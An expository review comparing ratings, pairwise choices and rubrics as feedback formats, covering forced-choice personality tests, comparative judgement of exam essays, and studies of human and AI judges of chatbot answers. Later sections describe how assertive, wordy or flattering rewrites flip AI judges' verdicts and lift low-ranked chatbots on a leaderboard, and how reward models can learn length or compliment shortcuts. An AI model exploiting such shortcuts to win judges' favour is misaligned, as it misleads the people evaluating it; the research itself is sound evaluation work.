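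This matters for rubrics, and for datasets like NVIDIA's, where annotators rate several qualities of one answer. Suppose a compliment adds 0.2 points to each of five criteria, and each criterion has one point of independent noise. The compliment adds one point to the total, while the noise grows only to 2.2 points, so a reward model can learn the shortcut more easily from the total than from a single rating. Extra criteria protect against a halo only if judges consider each one separately.

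### Forced choice and faking

A job applicant who has to rate "I finish what I start" from 1 to 5 on a personality test has an obvious shortcut, which is to tick 5 whether or not it is true. A row of 5s may also come from someone who tends to choose the ends of scales, so *What if applicants fake their responses?* (Seitz, 2025) models faking and response styles together.

A forced-choice test pairs the statement with another that is equally attractive, such as "I stay calm under pressure", and the applicant picks the one that fits better. Wanting to look good no longer gives the applicant a reason to prefer either statement, so the choice should depend on which is truer.

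Researchers measure faking by how many standard deviations scores rise when something is at stake. Viswesvaran and Ones (1999) found average rises of 0.50 to 0.70 on ordinary rating tests in experiments where people were told to fake. Cao and Drasgow (2019), in *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, found an average rise of only 0.06 on forced-choice tests.

That figure is probably too low. More than 120,000 of the people in the average came from one study, which compared applicants with a group whose results did not count. Trent and colleagues (2020) point out that nobody had told the second group this, and that they took the test alongside tests that did count. If both groups were trying to look good, their scores would differ little. Nguyen and McDaniel (2001) had earlier found average rises of 0.40 to 0.58 on forced-choice tests, and Adair (2014) found rises ranging from 0.15 for agreeableness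 to 0.70 for conscientiousness.

Individual experiments also disagree. Christiansen and colleagues (2005) found a rise of 0.26 with forced choice and 0.96 with ratings, while Heggestad and colleagues (2006) found about the same amount of faking in both formats. Forced choice seems to reduce faking overall, but how much depends heavily on the test.

Cao and Drasgow's results suggest why. Faking raised scores less when the designers had balanced the statements for social desirability, and more on traits that mattered for the job. Even if most people find "I finish what I start" and "I make friends easily" equally desirable, someone applying to be an accountant can guess that the first will impress the employer more.

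The same condition applies to feedback on AI answers. A comparison blocks a shortcut, such as favoring length or warmth, only if both answers are equal in that respect. Test designers can match their statements because they write them, but a company collecting preferences compares whatever its model writes. When one answer is longer or warmer, it keeps the full advantage that this gives it with raters.

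A company could keep only matched pairs, such as pairs of similar length, but this would discard cases in which the longer answer was better because it was more complete. Removing the shortcut this way would therefore also remove some sensitivity to quality. Matched pairs also contain no evidence about how much length should count, so they don't stop a reward model from rewarding length if it already does. The random-winner ties that Moya and colleagues propose do provide that evidence.

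### What forced choice cannot compare

The review *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* (2025) concludes that personality tests remain useful even though faking makes them less valid, and that many countermeasures have practical or psychometric drawbacks. The main drawback of forced choice is that scores may no longer be comparable between people.

Suppose a test has ten blocks, each with one statement for each of four traits. Applicants rank the four statements in each block, which earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, so everyone's points add up to 60. An applicant who is high on all four traits may get 15 points on each, and so may one who is low on all four. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. They show which of a person's traits are strongest, but not whether one person has more of a trait than another. They also distort the correlations between traits. If the four scores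 have equal variance, their average correlation must be −1/3, however the traits are actually related.

Preference data have the same gap, which is why a flaw shared by every answer stays hidden.

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2011) developed a repair, the Thurstonian item response model. It extends Thurstone's model by letting the impression a statement makes depend on the person's hidden traits:

P(choose statement 1 over 2) = Φ((m₁ − m₂ + a₁ × trait₁ − a₂ × trait₂) / s)

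Φ is the cumulative normal curve, m is a statement's general appeal, a is how strongly the statement depends on its trait, and s is the noise. The software estimates everyone's traits from all the choices together.

Pairing statements that point in opposite directions makes it possible to recover a person's level, which ordinary pairs don't show. Suppose Ann is one point above average in both diligence and calm, and Bob is one point below in both. If a is 1 for both "I finish what I start" and "I stay calm under pressure", the traits cancel, and Ann and Bob have the same chance of choosing the first statement. If the second statement is instead "I lose my temper easily", for which a is −1, then with equal appeal and s at 1.41, Ann chooses the diligent statement 92% of the time and Bob 8%.

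Almost any applicant can see which of those two statements an employer would prefer, so pairs that help to compare people protect poorly against faking. The gains in prediction are also uncertain. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2013) found that the model's scores correlated slightly better with outcomes than simple counts did, by 0.09 on average, but Lee and colleagues (2018) found that the simplest counting method did better.

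The absolute level of quality is easier to recover for AI answers. A company can have raters compare some of them with an answer whose quality experts have already established, and use that answer as a fixed point for judging the rest.

### Seven experiments on comparing and rating

Shah and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether comparing is less noisy than rating. They conducted seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 workers, who were paid 20 cents each and randomly assigned one of two versions. In one, they entered a number for each item, such as the distance between two cities. In the other, they saw items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number.

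To compare the versions, the team converted each worker's scores into choices by treating the higher-scored item in a pair as the one the worker chose. Equal scores counted as half an error.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when rating | Time to compare | Time to rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
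| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The times are medians for the whole task. Relevance and taglines have no correct answers, so their error is how often workers disagreed with one another.

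Direct comparison was more accurate every time, and leniency cannot be the reason. Each derived choice used two numbers from the same worker, and a worker who overestimates every distance by half still puts the distances in the right order. People seem to be better at telling which of two distances is longer than at estimating either one in miles. The rule for equal scores may account for a little of the gap.

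The time savings are smaller than they look, because each item appeared in just one pair and workers who compared gave half as many answers. Per answer, comparing was still faster for distances (about 10 seconds against 19) but slower for taglines (about 50 seconds against 34). Taglines are the closest of the seven tasks to judging a chatbot's answers, and comparing them lowered the error by only two percentage points.

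The team also pooled the answers of five workers at a time to estimate the true values in three of the tasks. For distances, comparisons gave about half the squared error of ratings, 0.17 against 0.33. For spelling mistakes, where the two formats had been almost equally noisy, the errors were nearly the same, at 0.35 for ratings and 0.36 for comparisons. Comparisons gave the better rank order in all three tasks.

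Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, later tested whether the two kinds of choices could have come from the same process. Using data from six of the experiments, they measured how much the winning rates differed between 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 derived from ratings. Then they shuffled the choices between the two groups many times and measured again. Only about three shuffles in a thousand produced a difference that large. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the method treats all the choices as independent although each worker made several. The difference doesn't show which format is right, because that requires knowing the error rates.

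These experiments are good evidence that untrained people's comparisons are less noisy than their ratings. But they can't show that comparing protects against a shortcut, because nothing in the tasks tempted workers toward a wrong answer.

### School essays in pairs

Examiners have tried comparisons on pupils' essays, which are much more like a chatbot's answer. In comparative judgement, they read two essays at a time and decide which is better. A Bradley–Terry model then turns the decisions into a score for each essay.

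Benton and Gallacher could test this against ordinary marking because 16 experienced examiners had compared the same 150 GCSE essays, each about 500 words long, in random pairs. A comparison took 3.5 minutes on average. Marking one essay took about 7 minutes, a rough figure based on examiners' recollections. Each comparison covers two essays, so comparing produces about four times as many essay judgements in the same time.

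The test was how well each set of scores correlated with the pupils' other English results:

| Scoring method | Verdicts per essay | Minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with English literature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons rebuilt from marks | 13.4 | 93.8 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| One mark | 1 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted for the examiner | 1 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
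| Two marks, adjusted | 2 | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Average of 17 marks | 17 | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Benton and Gallacher rebuilt the comparisons by taking every pair from the real exercise and looking up which essay a marker had scored higher. The results were about as good as those from the real comparisons. Seeing two essays side by side had not improved the examiners' decisions, although they made them in a quarter of the time.

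This conflicts with the crowd experiments, where choices rebuilt from ratings were worse. The most likely explanation is that examiners have practiced using a detailed mark scheme out of 40, while few people have practiced estimating the frequency of a piano note. If so, comparing should help casual raters more than judges who have learned a well-defined scale.

Marking was also more efficient. Two adjusted marks took 14 minutes per essay and did slightly better than 23.5 minutes of comparisons. Marks show how far apart two essays are, and reducing them to a win for one essay discards this information. These results come from one exam in one subject, so they don't establish that marking is better in general. Benton and Gallacher suggest that quick marks out of ten, adjusted in the same way, might take even less time.

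### Reliability from random data

Supporters of comparative judgement have reported remarkable reliability. Whitehouse and Pollitt, in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, gave a figure of 0.97 for 564 geography essays and 23 judges. The usual measure is

reliability = (V − E) / V

where V is the variance of the essays' estimated scores and E is the average squared error of those scores. It estimates the share of the variance that is real.

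Whitehouse and Pollitt used adaptive pairing, in which software pairs essays that have done about equally well so far. This avoids wasting comparisons on essays of obviously different quality. But an essay that wins its first comparisons by luck is then compared with other winners, and seldom again with the essays it supposedly outranks. The scores of lucky and unlucky essays move apart, and V grows. With E at 1, an increase in V from 4 to 10 raises reliability from 0.75 to 0.90, even if the essays' real quality hasn't changed.

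Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, simulated judges who chose at random and still got reliabilities above 0.8. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, found that adaptive pairing also inflated reliability with real examiners. Reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairing and 0.82 when examiners compared every essay in a subset with every other. A separate exercise without adaptive pairing had a reliability of only 0.70, but its scores agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks.

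According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), the criticism led the company Digital Assess to make its pairing less adaptive, and No More Marking, which runs the largest platform, to stop investigating its own adaptive scheme. Kimbell, in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, describes a fix by the team behind the original software. Adaptive pairing can still get more information from each decision, but the usual formula is a poor way to show this.

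A safer check splits the judges into two random groups, computes scores from each group's comparisons, and correlates the two sets. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, applied both methods to 101 datasets. The median reliability was 0.91 by the usual formula and 0.79 by splitting the judges. Splitting slightly underestimates reliability because each group supplies only half the data, and a standard correction would raise 0.79 to about 0.88. Kinnear and colleagues recommend aiming for at least 0.8 on the usual formula, without adaptive pairing, and collecting about ten times as many comparisons as items.

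However, more comparisons don't always help. In three studies, ordinary consumers compared coffees, ice creams or pizzas, and reliability stayed below 0.8 even with more than 100 comparisons per item. People's tastes differ, and the formula doesn't distinguish a difference in taste from a careless choice.

### Length, handwriting and blank answers

Reliable comparisons could still reflect a bias the judges share toward something irrelevant, such as length. Benton and Gallacher found that very short essays tended to score badly, while very long ones did no better than those of average length. The pattern was much the same whether examiners compared essays or marked them, so comparing hadn't made them rely more on length. But the pattern doesn't show whether length influenced them at all, since the shortest essays may really have been the worst.

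Chambers and Cunningham (2022), in *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement*, changed one feature at a time in 40 physical education exam scripts. Volunteers copied the scripts by hand and altered the neatness, the handwriting, or the spelling and grammar, or replaced some wrong answers with blanks. None of these changes should have affected the mark, and the study did not test length. Ten experienced examiners ranked the scripts in packs of four, and each examiner saw only one version of any script.

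Replacing wrong answers with blanks lowered a script's result by the equivalent of about 5.2 marks out of 60. Legible handwriting added about 4.7 marks, although this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Better spelling and grammar added 1.3 marks and neatness about 1, but neither effect was distinguishable from zero. There were only ten scripts per feature, so the data are also compatible with an effect of nearly five marks for spelling and about eight for neatness.

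Some of the examiners knew that handwriting could bias them. One reported trying to ignore it, and another remarked that prejudice enters more easily when reading a whole paper than when marking one question at a time. Older studies of trained examiners using detailed mark schemes found no effect of handwriting on marks, which fits that remark, but nobody tested it by having markers score these same 40 scripts.

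The blanks are the clearer case, because a mark scheme gives zero for both a wrong answer and a blank. An examiner who applies the scheme question by question can't favor the wrong answer, but one who ranks whole scripts can. A judge of chatbots with the same preference would favor an assistant that confidently but wrongly says the Eiffel Tower opened in 1887 over one that admits it doesn't know the year.

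## Experiments that put the same answers to people in two formats

Since 2023, several teams have had people judge the same AI-written answers in two feedback formats. Because the answers are identical, any difference in the judgments must come from the format, the people judging or chance.

### Ratings against choices

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, ran the first test of this kind on a language model. They took 500 pairs of answers by Alpaca-7B, a small model of the time, and hired 26 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half the workers saw each pair and chose the better answer or a tie. The other half rated the 1,000 answers from 1 to 7, one at a time. They combined three workers' judgments in each format and, for the ratings, counted the higher-rated answer in each pair as the winner.

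| Result | Share of pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Both formats favor the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both formats give a tie | 13.3% |
| The ratings tie, but the choices have a winner | 27.5% |
| The choices tie, but the ratings have a winner | 17.5% |
| The formats favor opposite answers | 14.2% |

The formats disagreed on about 59% of the pairs. (The paper's text has 58%, but its tables give that figure for GPT-3.5, which judged a larger set.) Most of these disagreements involved a tie. In 45% of pairs, one format had a winner and the other a tie, while the formats favored opposite answers in only 14%. Ties depend on design details such as the tie button's label, which here included an instruction to use the button sparingly. About 80% of the ratings were also above 4, which left few steps to separate the answers. Still, when both formats had a winner, the winners differed a third of the time.

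Some mismatch between ratings and choices would occur even if the format had no effect, because people disagree with each other. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement among the choosers by comparing one worker's choice with the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. The same scoring gives 63.1% agreement between the ratings and choices in the table above, and would give about 56% for random verdicts with the same shares of ties. So a panel of raters agreed with a panel of choosers about as well as one chooser agreed with three others.

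Three people's combined verdict should vary less than one person's, so the format may have had a real effect. But nobody repeated either format with a second panel, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

Raters also disagreed with each other about the same answer. One worker's rating differed from the rounded average of three others by 1.08 points on average. The ratings of two compared answers differed by an average of 1.58 points when both formats favored the same answer, and 1.28 points when they favored opposite answers. The gap between two answers was often not much larger than the raters' disagreement about one of them.

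### What people noticed

The workers' explanations suggest how the format might change their judgments. Separate groups of choosers and raters explained their verdicts on 50 pairs, and Bansal and colleagues published a few examples. In one, the prompt asked what the video game series Age of Empires is and included a text about it. One answer summarized the text, and the other copied it almost word for word. All three choosers preferred the copy because they found it more informative. The three raters gave the copy an average of 4 and the summary an average of 5, and two of them complained that the copy did not summarize anything.

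Another prompt gave a long list of rules for writing a puzzle question, and both answers broke several of them. The raters checked the answers against the rules and gave the longer one a 2 and the shorter one a 4. Two of the three choosers picked the longer answer, and one of them explained that the shorter one was a bit boring.

In both cases the raters checked an answer against the task, and the choosers noticed what one answer had and the other lacked. That could make choosers more likely to take a shortcut, such as favoring the answer with more detail. However, a few selected examples are weak evidence, and the paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which raters favored denser answers and choosers favored accurate ones.

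The full data show no preference for longer answers in either format. Chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and ratings did not rise with length. This may be because the team limited answers to 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, which left little room for padding.

The two formats agreed when one answer was plainly wrong. One question asked for Manchester United's leading goal scorer, and one answer gave the right name while the other gave a wrong one. All three people who chose between the answers picked the right one. The raters gave the right answer 7 and the wrong one 1, so only the ratings recorded how large the difference was.

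### Seeing the other answer

Rating an answer differs from choosing between two because the rater gives a number and sees only one answer. Bansal and colleagues tried to separate these two differences with a third format, in which annotators saw both answers and rated each from 1 to 7. These ratings implied a different result from the single-answer ratings for 58% of 500 pairs, and the choices differed from the single-answer ratings about as often. Seeing the rival answer may therefore matter more than giving a number. The earlier caution applies here too, since two panels that both rated single answers might also have disagreed about many pairs.

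Ratings and pairwise choices can agree closely when the same person gives both with both answers in view. In NVIDIA's 2024 HelpSteer2 data, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of a choice and the difference between the two answers' helpfulness ratings. The annotators chose after rating, so some may have stuck to what they had already decided.

The second answer on the screen had about the same advantage in both formats. It got the higher rating in 39.3% of pairs and the lower one in 33.9%. When annotators chose between the two answers instead, it won 41.6% of pairs and lost 36.5%. The second answers may have been slightly better, or annotators may have favored whatever they had read last. If position caused the advantage, asking for ratings did not remove it.

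When two answers had the same rating, annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that choices reveal differences too small to show on a five-point scale. Some of this consistency is probably chance, because each pair had three to five annotators, who could not declare a tie, and the team kept the three most similar verdicts. If three people tossed coins to decide which answer was slightly better, they would all agree a quarter of the time, and with five people at least three would always agree.

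### Testing with the format used in training

The choice of format can also affect which system looks best. Bansal and colleagues had too little human feedback to train on, so they trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each prompt. For 553 prompts, people judged these picks against answers from a stronger OpenAI model.

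The reward model trained on choices had a clear lead over the one trained on ratings only when people also judged the answers by choosing between them. In that format, randomly selected Alpaca answers won 33.9% of the time. Selecting answers with the model trained on ratings raised this to 39.2%, and selecting them with the model trained on choices raised it to 45.1%. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 5.0 points for the model trained on ratings and 4.3 for the one trained on choices.

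Ratings tie more often, which shrinks every difference, but ties can't fully explain the result because the gain from training on choices fell from 11.2 points to 4.3, while the gain from training on ratings hardly changed. The loss function doesn't explain the pattern either. The team converted the ratings into pairs, trained both reward models with the pairwise loss, and found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 as the judge. A developer who trains and tests with choices may therefore overestimate the improvement. Without a known right answer, the experiment can't show which test was closer to the truth.

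The pattern does not always hold. Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two answers. The model trained on ratings scored 93.0%, even though the task might seem to suit a model trained on choices. The model trained on choices scored 92.7% when the loss accounted for the strength of each preference, and 91.5% when it used only the winner.

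GPT-3.5's verdicts also give a rough idea of what each format costs. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings and $600 for 46,500 choices, or about 0.6 cents per rating and 1.3 cents per choice. A choice cost about twice as much because the team asked for each one twice, with the answers in both orders, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. Comparing every pair also takes more verdicts. Five answers to one prompt need five ratings, which cost 3 cents in total, but they form ten pairs, which cost 13 cents to compare.

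### Lawyers, choices and rubrics

We can only tell which format is more accurate if we know which answers are better. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. They told it to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision and completeness. One task was to find the provisions in a services contract that a change of control would trigger.

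The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer got one answer from each level and judged them in only one format. The lawyer either scored all three answers against a rubric that experts had written for that task or chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs, with no ties allowed. The rubrics gave points for required elements and took points off for faults such as invented material. The study therefore compares pairwise choices with rubric scores and doesn't show how a single overall rating would have performed.

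| Measure | Choices | Rubric scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank correlation with the intended order (pooled verdicts) | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Pairs in the intended order (individual verdicts) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per verdict | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The correlation of 0.908 overstates how reliable individual lawyers were, because it pools the choices of about 17 lawyers for each pair of levels. Individual choices went against the intended order a third of the time, but if 17 independent judges are each right 67% of the time, their majority is right 93% of the time.

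Pooling helps a rubric only if its criteria measure what differs between the answers. Otherwise, as Yang and colleagues point out, adding more lawyers will only produce the wrong order more precisely. Here most criteria did not separate the levels. When the team compared two answers on one criterion, the answers got the same points about three quarters of the time. For example, an excellent answer and an intermediate one might both get the point for citing the right clause, even if only one explains what the clause means for the client. When the points differed, the better answer scored higher only slightly more often than it scored lower. An excellent answer got more points than a good one in 13.3% of comparisons and fewer in 11.1%.

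Other rubrics might have done better. Harvey, the legal AI company that supplied the tasks, explained the purpose of 84 criteria from five of the rubrics, and 80% of them related to one of the six ways the levels differed. Most of these criteria concerned completeness, so the rubrics may have missed differences in judgment or nuance.

The intended order itself is also in some doubt. Lawyers with four to seven years' experience followed it in 74% of their choices, compared with 56% for those with 20 years or more. The most senior lawyers may have been less careful, or they may have valued something else. Yang and colleagues had checked the levels with one veteran lawyer and with GPT-5.4, which made pairwise choices and chose the higher level in a little over two thirds of cases. Checking the levels this way may have given the choice format a slight advantage.

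Choices also took less time than rubric scores. Ordering three answers took about 6 minutes with three choices and 14 minutes with three rubric scores. At $125 an hour, the rate the study used for most of the lawyers' time, a choice cost $4 and a rubric score $10. This advantage shrinks as the number of answers grows. Six answers form 15 pairs, which would take 29 minutes to compare, about the same as six rubric scores. A company could skip some of the pairs to save time. However, a rubric also shows where an answer lost points.

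### Longer or better?

The higher-level answer, which was intended to be better, was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. A judge who always picked the longer answer would therefore have followed the intended order far more closely than the lawyers did. The lawyers were clearly not judging by length alone, but it may have influenced them.

To test this, Yang and colleagues invited lawyers back to judge some of their pairs again with the lengths reversed. They kept the excellent answer and had Claude lengthen the intermediate one, without changing its quality, until it was longer than the excellent one by the original difference. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the new intermediate answer would have about 3,000. Twelve lawyers judged 300 such pairs. The excellent answer had won 70.3% of the original pairs but only 43.7% of the new ones.

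A simple model divides the original result into two parts. It assumes that being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it:

before: 70.3 = 50 + Q + L

after: 43.7 = 50 + Q − L

L is the part associated with length and Q is everything else, both in percentage points. Solving the equations gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage above chance, and if both answers had the same length, the excellent one would win 57% of the time. With only 12 lawyers, the estimate is imprecise, and the 95% interval for length's share runs from about 44% to 94%.

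A shortcut may account for less than 66% of the advantage. Completeness was one of the six qualities that defined the levels, and a complete legal answer needs more words. The rewriting may also have improved the weaker answers. Excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones, so reversing the lengths meant roughly tripling the intermediate answer. Claude would have had trouble doing that without adding some useful analysis. If it added any, the lawyers who switched to the longer answer may have been right.

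The lawyers typically spent less than two minutes on each pair, although the instructions allowed up to 20. Yang and colleagues suggest that lawyers may have chosen quickly partly because they relied on cues such as length, which is easy to see at a glance. But the size of the difference in length had little effect. Lawyers followed the intended order in 64% of pairs with the smallest gaps and 66% of those with the largest. The 66% figure is best read as a rough upper limit on how much of the advantage was due to length as a shortcut. A test that added only repetition or filler would give a clearer answer.

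Length seems to have had little effect on the rubric scores. The answer intended to be better was almost always the longer one, so scores that followed the intended order in 54% of pairs also favored the longer answer in only about 54%. But this also means the scores were almost as insensitive to intended quality as to length. Nobody scored the rewritten answers with the rubrics, so it is unclear whether rubric scores would have followed the intended order more often than choices did when the longer answer was meant to be worse.

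All eight AI judges that Yang and colleagues tested showed a similar gap, following the intended order more often when choosing between answers than when using rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 followed it 89% of the time with choices and 47% with rubrics. Because the answers were the same, a high figure could again reflect attention to length as well as good judgment.

### The same experts, twice

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the same experts judged the same items in both formats, which nobody did in the experiments with crowd workers and lawyers. The items were paintings instead of AI answers. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 works on five aspects, including composition, color and overall quality. Each specialist covered 50 paintings of one type. They rated each painting from 1 to 5, took a two-day break, and then compared 612 pairs of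 the same paintings, with ties allowed.

The experts used the rating scale very differently. One expert's average was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. One gave the extreme scores of 1 and 5 in 10% of ratings, and another did so in 81%. They differed this much even though everyone had seen reference paintings illustrating each score and could look at them again at any time.

The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all judges give the same ranking and 0 when their rankings have nothing in common, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts had also discussed the paintings and sorted them into high, medium and low quality. Rankings from comparisons put a high, a medium and a low painting in the right order 92% of the time, versus 86% for rankings from ratings. The advantage of comparisons was largest for overall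 quality and artistic conception and smallest for color, so comparing seems to help most when the criterion is vague.

But a ranking from comparisons is based on far more data, since each expert compared every painting with about 24 others. A fairer test turns each expert's ratings into implied choices on the same pairs. Agreement among the five experts (kappa) was then 0.373 for real choices and 0.306 for implied ones. The advantage of comparisons is smaller on this test, but it doesn't depend on the number of judgments. Some of it may come from practice, because the experts already knew the paintings when they compared them.

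The ratings took about 7 hours in total, or roughly 28 minutes per expert, while the comparisons took 108 hours, or roughly 7 hours per expert. Each verdict took a similar time, 7 to 8 seconds, but there were 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings. Adding more raters would have taken less time than collecting comparisons. One expert's comparisons, which took about 7 hours, gave a ranking that correlated at 0.86 with the one from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts' ratings, which took about an hour and a half in total, gave a ranking that correlated at 0.91 with the one from all five experts' ratings. The comparison is rough because the two correlations are with different rankings, but the difference in time is large. Benton and Gallacher reached a similar conclusion about school essays.

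Zhao and colleagues propose using both formats. Comparisons determine the order, and a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on fix the scale. With these anchors, scores from two statistical methods differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.28 without them. This is a practical way to recover the absolute level of quality that comparisons leave out, but if all the experts overrate the same polished painting, their agreement will make it look like a good anchor.

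### How strong a preference is

Whitfill and Slocum proposed asking people how much they would pay for the better answer, and tried this with five labelers and more than 25,000 pairs of answers. The labelers said informally that giving an amount took 6–10% longer than just choosing. The money was hypothetical, so labelers could exaggerate the amount without having to pay more.

The amounts can sensibly reflect how much two answers differ in quality. In one pair, one answer fully addressed a question about data structures and the other was only a spreadsheet error message. The labeler valued the difference at 6.34 on the study's scale. In another pair, both answers correctly explained the term "nuclear family", but one was more formal and informative, and the difference was worth 0.13.

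Whitfill and Slocum then checked whether the amounts matched people's preferences between whole models. In 401 cases, a labeler judged pairs of answers from two models that differed on only three prompts, and also said which model was better overall. Training on the amounts favored the labeler's preferred model in 90% of cases, and training on plain choices did so in 83%. Because the same people supplied both kinds of judgment, the result shows that the amounts reflect what they care about, but it can't reveal a bias that affects both judgments.

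The team also trained a chatbot on the full dataset and had an AI judge sort the test pairs by whether the answers differed in substance or style. Training on amounts made this model much less sensitive to style but hardly improved its judgment of substance. Its agreement with the labelers fell from 66.7% to 55.6% on pairs that differed in style, and rose only from 44.8% to 47.2%, still below chance, on pairs that differed in substance.

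Graded comparisons are a simpler option. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember personal details, includes a small test of whether the grades are reliable. Participants compared answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, some written with access to their personal information and some without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier verdicts.

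They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 pairs, or 68%. When they had originally called an answer much better, they preferred it again in 34 of 46 pairs (73.9%). When they had called it slightly better, they did so in 17 of 29 (58.6%). Strong preferences would plausibly last longer, but with so few pairs the gap could easily be chance.

The team nevertheless trained and tested its reward model only on the strong preferences, which made up 291 of the 821 judgments that had passed its quality checks. This probably removed many careless judgments, along with any small but real differences that people had noticed.

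## Experiments that plant a shortcut and watch an AI judge

The lawyers' verdicts were hard to interpret because the better answers were nearly always longer. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting the shortcut themselves. They have a language model rewrite an answer to make it wordier, more flattering or more confident in tone without changing its claims, and a judge gives a verdict on each version. If the verdict changes while the content stays the same, the wording must have caused the change. Most of these experiments use AI judges, which can evaluate thousands of answers cheaply and keep no memory of the earlier version.

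### Confident, wordy and flattering rewrites

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) used this method to compare two formats. Their judges were four open models, a small and a large one from each of the Llama and Qwen families. In the pairwise format, a judge saw two answers, in both orders, and could call a tie. In the absolute format, it saw one answer and scored it from 1 to 7. The team used the probabilities the judge assigned to the possible verdicts, which removes most of the randomness of relying on a single reply.

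One dataset was MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six chatbots from 2023. In one question, passengers get on and off a bus until 25 are left, and the user asks how many boarded at the start. One chatbot answered 15, but the correct answer is 38. A model then rewrote the answer in different styles, with instructions not to correct any errors. The assertive version calls it "indisputable" that 15 people boarded, the wordy version reaches 15 "upon meticulous examination", and the flattering version thanks the user for an interesting problem.

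The team recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, rewrote the losing answer, and asked again. A flip means the judge then preferred the rewritten answer.

| Rewrite of the losing answer | Flips with pairwise choices | Flips with absolute scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordier | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

For individual judges, the rates ranged from 26% to 43% when they chose between answers and from 7% to 12% when they scored them. The large judges did no better than the small ones. Tripathi and colleagues call the third rewrite sycophantic, but it only adds courtesy and encouragement, so the result doesn't show how judges treat an answer that agrees with a user's false claim.

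The other dataset had 400 prompts that each combined a question with three formatting rules, such as including a keyword or writing exactly three paragraphs. A program can check these rules, and the judges were told to consider nothing else. When two answers followed all the rules and differed only in style, the right verdict was a tie. The judges' scores tied in 85–93% of these pairs, but when choosing between the two answers, the judges called a tie in only 2–7%, even though they had that option. Their choices leaned toward the rewritten answers.

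This test made it easy for scoring to look better. Both answers followed every rule, so both probably deserved the top score of 7, and a bonus for tone can't lift an answer above that. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would have produced ties in 100% of pairs.

In a third test, the team wrote answers that broke one, two or all three rules, made them more assertive, and paired them with plain answers that followed every rule. Without the assertive tone, the two large judges usually preferred the answer that followed the rules in both formats. With it, their pairwise choices became much less accurate, especially when the weaker answer broke only one or two rules. The accuracy of their absolute scores hardly changed, and a judge that ignored all differences between answers couldn't have scored them this accurately.

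Tripathi and colleagues also tried to manipulate a leaderboard. They ranked the six MT-Bench chatbots by their wins and losses, made the answers of the three lowest-ranked ones more assertive, and ranked all six again. When the judge compared answers, the three climbed considerably. The ranking from scores changed less, but it wasn't very good, since its bottom three included GPT-4, the strongest chatbot of the six.

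### What a flip leaves open

In the MT-Bench test, a flip is a change from the judge's earlier verdict, which may have been wrong. If the judge first preferred the worse answer, a flip corrects the mistake, though for a bad reason.

Some verdicts change even when nobody edits an answer. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, varying the order. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its majority verdict for that pair. A flip rate based on single replies should therefore be compared with how often verdicts flip when the answers are unedited. This matters less for Tripathi and colleagues, who used probabilities and averaged over both orders.

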